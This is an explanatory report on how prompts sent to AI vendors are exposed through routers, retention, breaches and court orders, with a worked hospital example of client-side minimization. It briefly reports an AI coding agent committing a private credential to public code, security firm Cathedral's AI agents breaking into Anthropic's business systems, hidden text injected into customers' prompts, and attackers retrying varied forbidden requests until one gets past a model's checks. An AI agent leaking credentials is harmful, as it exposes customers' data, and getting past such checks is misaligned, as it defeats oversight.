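# Client-side data minimization as protection against AI vendor failures

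## What does an AI vendor receive, and what can the customer hold back?

Client-side data minimization means deleting, replacing or withholding confidential details in a text before it goes to an AI model on another company's servers. The company that runs the model and answers customers' requests is the vendor, or provider. "Client-side" means that the work happens on equipment the customer controls. The principle of data minimization is older than language models. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) defines it as limiting the collection of personal information to what a specified purpose requires, a rule that European data-protection law also contains.

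People and organisations now send AI vendors personnel files, medical letters, contracts and source code, and then have little control over what happens to the text. Attackers sometimes break into vendors' systems, vendors sometimes violate their own policies, and courts can order vendors to keep data. Minimization limits what such failures can expose, on the assumption that they will happen.

Suppose that a personnel officer at a hospital types this invented request into a chat application:

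> "Dr. Maria Keller, 47, the only children's heart specialist in Norhaven, has been on sick leave since 3 March with breast cancer. Her salary is €9,400 a month. Draft the letter about her sick pay."

The letter is routine, and the answer arrives within seconds. In those seconds several companies may have held the whole text in readable form.

### The path of the request

The vendor receives more than the text the officer types. The application adds instructions for the model, the earlier messages of the conversation and any attached files. If the model can use tools, such as a search engine or a staff database, the application also adds the results those tools returned. All of this together is the prompt. Many applications resend the entire conversation with every new message, so a diagnosis the officer typed once is sent again with each follow-up question.

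At this first stage, the officer and the hospital's IT department can read the text. The application's maker can too, if the application runs on the maker's servers. Copies may remain in the chat history, the application's logs and analytics software. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026), which tests eight techniques for protecting prompts, includes among its risks a software component inside the application that sends data about prompts to an outside monitoring company. The trusted area can extend beyond the device, though. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) includes an employer's own servers in the "trusted local environment" when the employer runs an assistant for its staff and passes only the final request to a vendor.

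The prompt travels from the device under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption that web browsers use. TLS prevents anyone tapping the line between two machines from reading the data, but the receiving machine, which belongs to the vendor or an intermediary, must decrypt the request to act on it. OpenAI, the vendor of ChatGPT, says its encryption covers content between the customer and OpenAI, and between OpenAI and its service providers. For requests to its American and European regional addresses, OpenAI uses a service of the network company Cloudflare to end the TLS connection and decrypt the text within the chosen region.

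An ordinary AI service works on readable text because computing on encrypted text is too slow. Fully homomorphic encryption can in principle let a vendor process text that stays encrypted throughout, but Agyemang and colleagues put its running time at 10,000 to 100,000 times the normal one for models above 100 million parameters, a small size for a language model.

Many requests also pass through a router, an intermediary that forwards them to the vendor running the model. Customers use a router to reach many models through a single account. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a router handles a request. The router checks the customer's credential, picks one of its own accounts with a vendor, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, relays the answer and records the usage for billing. The customer's encrypted (TLS) session ends at the router,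 which opens a second one to the vendor. Between the two sessions, the prompt, the tool results, any passwords in them and the answer all exist as plain text on the router's machine. The router doesn't have to break the encryption, because it is a legitimate endpoint of both connections. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that a growing share of the traffic from AI agents (programs in which a model works through a task with tools) passes through at least one such intermediary.

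Routers vary widely in how much data they keep. OpenRouter, a large one, promises not to store prompts or answers unless the customer opts in. The exceptions are material it flags as possible child sexual abuse imagery and some endpoints with their own retention rules. It screens all traffic for such imagery, samples a small number of prompts to sort them by topic, and records metadata such as length and response time for every request. LiteLLM keeps far more on its hosted gateway. Under its *Data Retention Policy*, the company keeps prompts, answers and logs while the customer's account is active and for 30 days after the customer closes it.

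A request may pass through more than one intermediary before it reaches the model, and the customer normally knows only the address of the first. Some intermediaries are resellers, which sell access to models that somebody else runs, and some marketplaces send the request to the cheapest reseller. A reseller that turns on request logging can read and keep the prompts, as the anoni.net community explains in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). *AEX* (2026), a proposal for tracing requests through such chains, also lists software that inserts default text, gateways, and separate logging components as possible intermediaries.

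The host is the company whose servers run the model. It may be the model's developer, or a firm that has downloaded an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Either may rent its machines from a cloud company, which then becomes one more party with possible access. The host's staff and systems can read the prompt, and this is where most of the lasting copies arise. OpenAI documents its own in some detail:

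- Logs for detecting abuse may contain prompts and answers. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or if protecting its services or other people from harm makes it necessary.
- Some functions store "application state" so that a task can continue later. Stored conversations stay until the customer deletes them.
- A cache on the machines that run the model may hold encrypted intermediate results computed from the prompt, for at most 24 hours.
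- If the model calls an outside tool, the tool's operator receives data under its own retention policy.

Retention periods vary by vendor. Google's *Data logging and sharing* gives a default maximum of 55 days for logs of requests to its Gemini models, but logs that a developer saves to a dataset have no set limit. Backups can keep data beyond any of these periods, because a backup made on Monday still contains the log entry that the vendor deletes on Tuesday.

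Some vendors offer zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store prompts and answers after processing a request. ZDR reduces the number of copies, but the vendor still receives the text, and there are exceptions. OpenAI retains images that its scanner flags as possible child abuse material even under ZDR, and stored conversations and several other functions are not eligible for ZDR. OpenRouter warns that search engines and other outside services attached to a request follow their own policies.

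The prompt reaches the model last. Producing an answer does not change the model's parameters, so Dr. Keller's diagnosis can become part of the model only if the vendor later trains on stored prompts. The finished letter then goes back through the same companies in reverse order. If it repeats her name and salary, each company handles those details again.

### Seven ways for a vendor to fail

A customer can inspect hardly any of these copies, so it has to rely on the companies that hold them. This can go wrong in seven ways.

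1. Outside breach: attackers get into a vendor's systems and copy prompts, as they did at three hosting companies in 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*.
2. Insider access: an employee or contractor with access to the logs reads or takes what they have no business reading.
3. Retention against policy: the vendor keeps text that it undertook not to keep, on purpose or through a badly configured system. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports ZDR settings that providers ignored.
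4. Forwarding to others: the vendor hands the request to a company the customer has never heard of. In OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the router announced checks of network paths for exactly this.
5. Secondary use: the vendor uses prompts for something besides answering them, such as analytics or training. A model trained on prompts may later reproduce pieces of them for strangers.
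6. Legal compulsion: a court or an authority orders the vendor to preserve prompts or hand them over.
7. Changed terms: the vendor alters its conditions, openly and perhaps for good reason. The vendor Anthropic, for example, introduced 30-day retention for business customers who want its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported.

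These failures call for different defences. A vendor that really stores nothing has little to hand over if it is ordered to produce last month's prompts, but an intruder on a running server can still copy prompts as they come in. According to anoni.net, the requests stolen in two of the three breaches of 2026 included some that customers could have believed were safe because they were marked ZDR. A contract can forbid forwarding and secondary use, but it may also allow the vendor to change its terms. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, with written notice.

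How hostile the vendor is also matters. Agyemang and colleagues assume a curious but not malicious vendor, which logs requests, may train on them and may receive a subpoena, but does not single out one customer. Ganesh and colleagues allow for malicious parties. In either case, the vendor doesn't receive the details the hospital holds back. But a hostile reader, unlike a careless one, will try to piece together the clues left in what the hospital does send.

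### Four measures and where they act

Two of the measures change the text on the customer's side. Redaction deletes a sensitive detail or replaces it with an uninformative label such as [NAME]. The letter comes back addressed to [NAME], and the officer fills in the rest. Pseudonymization replaces the detail with a consistent substitute that the client can turn back into the original. Every mention of Dr. Keller becomes, say, "Person 1", the client's software keeps a record of the exchange, and it restores her name when the letter returns. The substitute may also be a surrogate, a realistic false value of the same type, such as another doctor's name. Or it may be a meaningless code kept in a lookup table, which is tokenization in the data-protection sense. (AI engineers use the same word for splitting text into the units a model processes, which is unrelated.)

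Both measures protect only the sensitive details that the software finds. Agyemang and colleagues treat the guarantee as depending entirely on the detector's recall, which is the share of the sensitive details in a text that it finds. A detector with 95% recall on email addresses lets 5% of them through to the vendor. Both measures can also reduce the answer's utility, which is how useful it is compared with the model's answer to the unaltered prompt.

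A local model, usually an open-weight one, runs on the customer's own device or servers. No vendor receives anything when the local model answers a request, so privacy does not depend on a detector finding all the sensitive text. However, the customer is limited to the quality of a model small enough to run on that hardware.

Confidential inference uses confidential computing to keep the vendor from reading the prompt. The customer still sends the complete prompt, so this is not strictly client-side minimization, but it serves the same purpose. The model runs on the vendor's side inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose memory should be unreadable even to the machine's operator. Before sending anything, the client's software checks an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the code running in the TEE. Xie and colleagues caution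 that an attestation proves only which code is running, so someone must still establish that the code is harmless.

The difference in location affects how the TEE option scores in Agyemang and colleagues' benchmark. They counted the sensitive details in outgoing requests, and by that count the TEE option leaked 100% of them, the same as no protection. The figure correctly measures what left the device, but it doesn't measure whether the vendor could read those details, which depends on the hardware when a TEE is used.

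### Sorting the details

A customer who wants to minimize the Norhaven prompt has to decide detail by detail what to hold back. A direct identifier, such as a full name or identity number, names a person by itself. A quasi-identifier, such as age, job or town, identifies a person only in combination with others. Other details identify nobody but would do harm if linked to a name. For every detail, whatever its type, the customer also has to ask whether the model needs it to write the letter.

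| Detail | Kind | Does the model need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. Maria Keller | Direct identifier | No; the client can insert the name afterwards |
| 47 | Quasi-identifier | No |
| The only children's heart specialist | Quasi-identifier | No |
| Norhaven | Quasi-identifier | No, though the country may decide which sick-pay rules apply |
| On sick leave | Sensitive fact | Yes |
| Since 3 March | Quasi-identifier for anyone who noticed the absence | Yes, if the pay depends on its length |
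| Breast cancer | Sensitive fact | No |
| €9,400 a month | Sensitive fact | Yes, if the model is to calculate the pay |

Deleting only the name would achieve very little. Norhaven has only one children's heart specialist, so the job and the town together still identify Dr. Keller, and the diagnosis is still in the text. Working out whom a text is about after someone has removed the identifiers is called re-identification, and here it would take one search of a hospital's website.

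The salary is harder, because it is both sensitive and useful. Zhou and colleagues give a rule for such conflicts. The customer can keep each detail, generalize it ("a city in the U.S." for New York) or redact it, and should choose the combination that maximizes privacy with utility ≥ γ, the lowest quality of answer the customer will accept. A detail that the task cannot do without therefore stays in, however sensitive it is. The officer could still avoid sending the salary by doing the arithmetic in the hospital's payroll system and asking the model only for the wording, with a blank for the amount.

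If the model is to do the calculation, a minimized version might read: "An employee has been on sick leave since 3 March. The monthly salary is €9,400. Draft the letter about sick pay." The officer would add the country or the employer's rules if the letter depends on them. If the vendor leaked this prompt, it would expose a date and a salary, but no name, illness, job or town.

The vendor would still hold the account details. Agyemang and colleagues say their techniques do not protect the timing or volume of requests, and they note that redacting a company's name does not hide it from a vendor that already knows the employer through billing. The hospital pays for its account under its own name, so a colleague who got hold of the vendor's records could combine the employer, the date and the salary to guess whose letter it was.

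## What have vendor failures exposed?

Customers rarely find out that someone has read their prompts. The copying happens on another company's machine, and in several 2026 cases that company hadn't noticed it either. The limited evidence comes from notices companies published after breaches and from one large experiment in which researchers planted traps in their own prompts.

### Bait in two million prompts

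Dragos, a company that specialises in securing industrial systems, ran the experiment. Constantin reports that its team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. HD Moore, the company's chief research officer and the creator of the security-testing tool Metasploit, published the results on 19 November.

Each prompt contained secrets that existed nowhere else, which security researchers call canaries. Some were web links or passwords, and others were access keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The keys worked, but their accounts were empty, and Dragos logged all activity in them. There was no legitimate reason to try a key. Each secret was sent in only one request, so any use of it identified the leaked prompt. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), the team could also tell which model,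 router and privacy setting that prompt had used.

Dragos still had to find out which companies a request passed through. Moore compares its method to traceroute, a standard program that lists the machines between two points on the internet. Every request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the fetch. The team also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router on the path wrapped the next company's error message in its own, so the reply showed the chain of companies. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

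### Break-ins at three hosts

Attackers were stealing data from three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dates from mid-July. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent to one host during a few short windows in late October, along with a couple of hundred AWS keys.

Some of those keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. From this pattern, Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests at the point where they entered the host's systems, but this has not been confirmed. If Dragos is right, the interception probably happened before the host applied any retention setting, as KBY Technologies notes.

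In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag. Constantin quotes Moore: "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside."

The attackers were after credentials. They tested some keys within hours, listed the files in the accounts, searched for more passwords, and tried to switch on AI models that Amazon hosts and to add users of their own. The bait keys turned up in tens of thousands of requests to AWS. One attacker had apparently broken into two of the hosts, because secrets sent to both came into use together from a single rented server. As far as the researchers could tell, programs did this testing without a person involved, writes McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*. (McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, sells software that keeps credentials out of prompts.)

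The hosts were processing real customers' requests at the same time as the bait. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

### Readers already on the path

Some leaks required no break-in. On one open marketplace for model access, some sellers undercut the others, switched on ordinary request logging and read what came in. Dragos saw people on what looked like home internet connections open the planted links and try the passwords. One of them, using a Mac in France, took the passwords from two prompts and typed them in by hand. Another seller added about 1,000 tokens of hidden text to every prompt, according to McDaniel.

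A customer could end up with such a seller without choosing the marketplace, because one router was quietly forwarding part of its traffic there. Its operator told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

The finding most relevant to ZDR concerns a Chinese AI laboratory that Dragos does not name. KBY Technologies reports that from July to October, the lab's systems opened the secret links in over half of the prompts its models received from Dragos. The share was roughly two-thirds among requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", so the setting gave no visible protection. Prompts sent to American hosts that resell the lab's models triggered the same fetching program. A host can run a downloaded open-weight model without contacting the developer, so either these hosts were passing requests to the lab or the text reached it in some other way.

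Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt, someone posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

*Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) also reports that a large American provider opened a secret link more than two months after Dragos had sent it in a single request to the provider's search function. The provider still had the link after all that time, but this doesn't prove that an employee read the prompt, because a search service might revisit addresses automatically.

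### How far the evidence goes

There is hardly any innocent explanation for somebody using a canary key, because the key existed in only one request and a person or program must have taken it from there. A visit to a link is weaker evidence, since software may open links to make a preview or run a safety check. Timing helps distinguish these cases. McDaniel reports that automated visitors came back for the links on a schedule, two or three days after a request, whichever router had carried it, so somebody must have stored the links.

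The experiment detects a theft only if the thief tries a planted key or opens a planted link. Someone who copied the Norhaven letter to sell it, or out of curiosity about Dr. Keller, would do neither, so a provider that set off no alarms may still have leaked prompts.

The experiment also doesn't measure how common leaks are across the market. Dragos chose the services and the times, and its prompts were not a random sample of customers' traffic. A simple percentage would be misleading. In the October breach, the couple of hundred stolen keys amounted to about 0.01% of two million prompts, but the attackers took 100% of what Dragos sent that host during the windows. A hospital cannot estimate its own risk from either number. It would need to know how much of its traffic went through each host and how long every breach lasted, including undiscovered ones.

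### What the router and the hosts did next

OpenRouter responded on 22 November by removing three providers from its platform and withdrawing ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. The researchers had flagged some of these, and OpenRouter cut others as a precaution. It notified all potentially affected customers and said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. The company is adapting Dragos's method to run such checks continually, and a provider must now supply assurances and validation before it regains ZDR eligibility. Before these changes, customers who restricted their requests to ZDR endpoints were relying on a label that OpenRouter had not tested in this way.

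OpenRouter and Dragos each refer to three companies, but neither has named them or said whether they are the same three. OpenRouter links to notices from Together AI, Novita and Phala, and says that not every affected provider has published one. Phala offers confidential inference, as does NEAR AI, which had a separate case.

Together AI's *Security event* (2026) describes the exposure of some prompts that customers sent to its serverless service in June and July. For software testing, the company had sampled requests to three models and stored them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. An AI coding agent working on one of Together's public code projects then included a credential for that repository in the public code. An outsider found the credential and downloaded the samples. Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*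 (2026) reports that the samples contained five decoy credentials planted by security researchers. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that the outsider also tested secrets found in the samples.

The samples could be stolen because Together had kept them for a purpose other than answering the customer. Together has since made zero data retention the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

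Novita's notice describes a routing error, not a theft. The error sent some requests for models by the Chinese developer MiniMax to MiniMax's own service, which the customers' arrangements did not provide for. Novita concedes that third parties may have read or stored the contents, and it gives no dates. Such forwarding would explain how a prompt sent to an American host can reach a Chinese developer, but outsiders cannot tell whether the two findings are connected because Dragos has not named its laboratory.

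### Chat transcripts and keys at Fireworks

Fireworks AI, a host with more than 10,000 customers, lost a wider range of data. On 6 October 2026, it discovered that an outsider was using its internal credentials. The intruder had gained access to API keys and tokens (codes that let one program use another service) that some customers had stored with Fireworks for evaluation jobs. On 24 October, the attacker got in again through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists billing information, invoices, payment history and datasets among the losses.

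Fireworks attributes the attack to a criminal group that sells stolen access to AI models, a trade known as LLMjacking. The victim pays for the usage, and Google's security researchers have seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. A thief may therefore value a working key more than anything else in a prompt.

Three Fireworks customers then reported their own incidents. At Notion, which makes a digital workspace with a built-in AI assistant, the stolen data included chat transcripts. Notion had kept these for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their staff use AI, and had sent them to Fireworks for classification. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) puts the share of affected workspaces below 1%. For the vast majority of those workspaces, the transcripts had no label naming the writer or workspace and did not include tool call results.

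Fireworks had promised Notion in their contract that it would retain no data. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Notion learned during its investigation that Fireworks had retained some anyway. In its own update, Fireworks does not mention Notion and says that its inference service stores nothing by default and was unaffected. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Notion's is more specific because Notion had the stolen dataset.

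Notion's timeline also shows how little a customer can do after data is stolen from a vendor. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion about a small set of stolen data, which turned out to be synthetic test material. Notion cut the connection by the next morning and deleted all its data at Fireworks on 4 November. Two days later Fireworks reported that the thieves might have customer data as well, and the deletion could not remove any copies they had already taken.

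*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes the other two incidents. Uber says an attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the vendor. Uber's alerts did not go off. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of traces, the step-by-step records of what coding agents do. The traces contained unredacted credentials, which led to a tampered version of a popular extension. Cursor's marketplace cache served that version for about 11 hours on 29 October. No public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three incidents.

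Data can also be exposed without stolen credentials. In October 2026, 302.ai, which sells access to many developers' models, was found to have left storage open.

### Account details at the largest laboratories

In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had exported data from Mixpanel, an analytics company whose software OpenAI used on its website for developers. The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers, but not chats, API requests, passwords or payment details.

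In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet reported that month that Anthropic had confirmed a limited intrusion. The intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no conversations. Anthropic also said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

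In these cases, the leaked prompts came from hosts of other developers' models, from resellers and from one Chinese laboratory, while OpenAI and Anthropic lost account data. That is some reason to prefer having fewer companies between the user and the model, and Dragos itself advises customers to avoid reseller marketplaces. The cases are weaker evidence about how well the largest laboratories protect prompts, because the Mixpanel and Cathedral intruders got into an outside supplier and business software, not the servers that answer requests. A large laboratory can afford more security staff than a small host, but it also holds far more text that attackers might want.

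### What would removal have kept out?

How much client-side removal would have helped depends on what each company lost.

| Incident | Removal would have kept out | Removal would have left |
|---|---|---|
| Three breached hosts and the marketplace sellers | Keys, passwords, names and other details deleted before sending | The rest of the text, and possibly the credential attached to the request |
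| Chinese laboratory | Private links | The rest of the text |
| Together's test samples | Secrets and names in the prompts | The rest of the text |
| Novita's forwarding | Details the customer did not want MiniMax to see | The rest of the text |
| Notion's transcripts | Names, contract terms and passwords in the chats | The subject of each conversation |
| Cursor's traces | The credentials used in the later attack | The code and the agent's actions |
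| Uber's licence data | Nothing, if the software filters only prompts | The licence data |
| Fireworks' customer accounts | Nothing | Billing records and the keys that customers had stored there |
| 302.ai's open storage | Details missing from whatever customers had uploaded | Everything else in the files |
| Anthropic and Mixpanel | Nothing | Names, email addresses and other account details |

The Notion case comes closest to a test of partial removal. Most of the stolen transcripts carried no writer's name or workspace. The hospital in Norhaven could not expect that much anonymity from a vendor that bills it directly. But omitting those details does not protect people named in the chats. If the officer had typed the original request into Notion AI, the thief would have read Dr. Keller's name and diagnosis, whereas with the minimized version the thief would probably not even have learned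 who the employer was.

Notion could also have stripped names and passwords itself before sending chats to Fireworks, since a program that sorts chats by type of use seldom needs to know whom they are about. Cursor could have done the same with its traces. In both cases the data left the company through a background process, so it could have been filtered there as well as at the user's keyboard input. A keyboard filter would also miss credentials that a coding agent picks up from files and tool results, which its user may never have looked at.

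Clients cannot remove a secret that the vendor needs. Fireworks' customers had stored working keys so that their evaluation jobs could use other services, and a job cannot log in with a placeholder. The customers could only limit each key's access and replace it quickly after the theft. Uber's licence data was in a storage system, so a prompt filter would not have protected it. Uber would have had to mask the records before giving the vendor access.

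Account data is even harder to withhold, because the vendor needs to bill and contact the customer. An organisation can register a shared address, such as one for its IT department, instead of an employee's name, but it cannot easily hide that it is a customer. Metadata can also be revealing. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the Fireworks intruders obtained the names and descriptions of customers' resources. A hospital that removed every name from a set of letters but called the dataset "Keller sick leave" would still disclose one of the names.

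## How much do contracts and data-protection law protect?

Notion had a contract under which Fireworks would keep none of its data, but Fireworks kept some. A contract is still the obvious protection to try first. It does not reduce answer quality, since the vendor receives the full prompt, and it does not depend on software finding every name in a text.

### What a business customer can obtain

The basic document is a data processing agreement, which restricts the vendor to handling personal data on the customer's instructions. In the European Union, Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires this agreement between a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and every processor, a company that handles the data on its behalf. The agreement must cover security, confidentiality, subcontractors, deletion and audits.

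Customers have only a limited right to audit. Under OpenAI's *Data processing addendum*, a customer can request policies and other evidence of compliance once a year. It can also inspect, but only at its own expense, with minimal disruption, and where an inspection is necessary to confirm that OpenAI is keeping to the agreement. Few hospitals could pay for that, so most customers will settle for audit reports. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists several certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2, for which an outside auditor tests whether security controls worked over a period of time. A 2025 version of OpenAI's security terms offers customers "summary details" of these audits on request. Such a report may establish that the vendor has a deletion procedure and followed it in the cases the auditor sampled, but the hospital in Norhaven couldn't use it to find out what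 happened to one letter.

Under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, hospitals and health insurers must also sign a business associate agreement (BAA) with any company that handles patient information for them. A BAA covers only particular products and settings. OpenAI's does not cover web search with live internet access, according to OpenAI's data page, though search limited to stored pages can qualify. Anthropic's covers its programming tool Claude Code, when a customer uses it with an ordinary API key, only if the organisation has ZDR switched on. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, customers must also keep patient information out of the templates that fix the format of an answer, because Anthropic caches those separately and with less protection.

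All three large vendors also promise not to train on business customers' data without permission, but this doesn't rule out other uses, such as abuse monitoring. If the contract permits it, Anthropic may also anonymize an organisation's data for research or statistics and then keep it longer (*How long do you store my organization's data?*).

A contract's liability terms can limit how much a vendor must pay for breaking its promises. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lists a cap on total liability in OpenAI's business terms. If a vendor capped its liability at one year's fees, a hospital that had paid €5,000 that year could recover no more than that, whatever the leak had cost it. The cap would not bind Dr. Keller, who has signed nothing and can claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR.

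### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep

The vendors' published terms in late 2026 differ most in their exceptions. The Google column below describes Google Cloud's platform for businesses, not the developer service with the 55-day logs.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business default | Abuse logs for up to 30 days | API prompts and answers for up to 30 days | Caches for up to 24 hours; flagged prompts for up to 90 days |
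| Getting ZDR | Needs OpenAI's approval | Needs Anthropic's approval for each organisation | The customer changes settings and avoids certain features; standard online terms still allow logging of flagged prompts |
| Outside ZDR | Stored files, batch jobs, fine-tuning | Stored files, batch jobs, code execution, ordinary Team and Enterprise chat | Answers that draw on Google Search or Maps, the Deep Research agent |
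| Kept despite ZDR | Images flagged as possible child abuse | Results of safety checks; flagged prompts and answers for up to 2 years | Depends on the contract and the model |
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | The same, but up to 5 years in training data if the user allows training | 18 months by default; chats that staff have reviewed, up to 3 years |

ZDR covers only certain functions, so a customer can use one it doesn't cover without noticing. If the personnel officer uploads Dr. Keller's file to Anthropic's file store, the file stays there until somebody deletes it, even if the hospital has ZDR for ordinary requests. Anthropic's documentation calls this "a choice to step outside your ZDR arrangement". Google requires customers to do more themselves. According to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, one of its interfaces stores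 conversations unless the programmer switches storage off in the request. If the model consults Google Search, Google keeps logs for up to three days and the customer cannot disable them; for Google Maps, the limit is thirty days.

Protection depends on the contract as well as the settings. Google's logging of flagged prompts applies to customers who accepted its standard online terms, but not to those with a negotiated Master Agreement, which large organisations are more likely to have.

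Consumer accounts usually offer less protection. In its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google tells users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, and deleting a chat does not delete the copy that a reviewer has already handled. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company stores chats in de-identified form for five years if their owners allow training. Settings can shorten storage considerably. If a Gemini user turns off "Keep Activity", Google stores new chats for 72 hours, which is less than the 30-day default for many businesses. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days. But a consumer has no data processing agreement or BAA, and if an officer pastes a personnel file into a private account, none of the hospital's agreements cover that data.

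### The strongest models come with different terms

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic ended zero data retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days of storage for prompts and answers from Mythos-class models, which include Fable, on every platform that offers them. Customers with ordinary retention noticed no difference. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned in June that if customers had negotiated zero retention, using such a model voided the agreement for that traffic, with no opt-out.

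Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one gets through. A system that checks each request and then deletes it would miss the pattern. Anthropic says that by default no employee can read the stored text, and that a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations only through a controlled process, such as after an automated flag. A log records each access.

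Customers who reach these models through a cloud company face a second set of terms. Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* covers models that Google designates "Advanced AI", including Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. By accepting it, a customer instructs Google to store prompts and answers outside the customer's account for up to 30 days, "regardless of any previous elections". An administrator can accept it once per project in Google's web console, so one member of a hospital's IT staff could override a retention choice that the hospital's lawyers had negotiated. However, Google lets organisations restrict who may consent, and some model developers exempt approved projects.

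As a result, a customer can't tell from a model's name how long anyone will keep the prompt. A hospital with ZDR at OpenAI might find the same GPT model subject to 30-day logging at Google. The vendors' descriptions are also hard to reconcile. Anthropic says that data retained through Google Cloud stays there, while Google says Fable 5 customers must enable sharing of the data with Anthropic. Both can be true if Anthropic examines the logs within Google Cloud, but neither company explains this on its page.

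Many companies reacted badly to the June rule. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, quotes an anonymous adviser, whose firm works closely with Anthropic, describing an "almost allergic reaction". In July the heads of Microsoft and Palantir, Satya Nadella and Alex Karp, whose companies sell competing ways to use AI, warned that companies relying on the leading laboratories' models could lose their proprietary knowledge. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reports that large firms, including Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen, began to demand new guarantees, or reduced or ended their use of models.

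These reports show that customers were afraid and acted on it, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on business customers' data, which both companies deny. Security specialists told Forlini of another worry, that a vendor could learn how its customers work without training on their text. A no-training clause might not prevent that, but nobody has shown that it has happened.

The pressure changed the terms. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) restated the company's ZDR promise and previewed Private Safety Processing. This system keeps stored prompts on infrastructure the customer controls. Automated checks look for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Yet OpenAI's terms also cover what happens if it withdraws ZDR from a customer for a particular model. It may then keep encrypted logs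 on its own infrastructure, without human review unless the law requires it. It may instead keep flagged content and have people read it if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

Anthropic responded with a similar design. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps logs in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypts them with the customer's keys, and sends alerts to the customer's staff. More than 100 organisations helped shape it, including every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. The system is optional and Anthropic does not charge for it, though customers pay their cloud provider for storage. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that enterprise customers can now keep prompts and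 answers on their own servers. In the meantime, Anthropic has offered eligible customers temporary ZDR for Fable, but it may modify or withdraw that offer, according to its *Covered Models*. Subscribers outside the enterprise plans remain under the June rule, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

Both systems reduce the damage if someone steals the vendor's stored logs. They don't protect against an intruder who copies requests as they arrive, and they leave the hospital with a new archive of sensitive prompts to protect.

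### A court can override a deletion promise

The best-documented test of legal compulsion began in December 2023, when The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement over the use of its articles. Other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might delete their chats, and with them the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

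Until then, a user who deleted a chat could expect it to disappear from OpenAI's systems within about 30 days. Under the order, deleting a chat removed it from the user's screen, but OpenAI kept a copy in a separate system. *How Long Does ChatGPT Remember My Data?*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, says the order affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without ZDR. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with ZDR. OpenAI said the order did not change its training policies.

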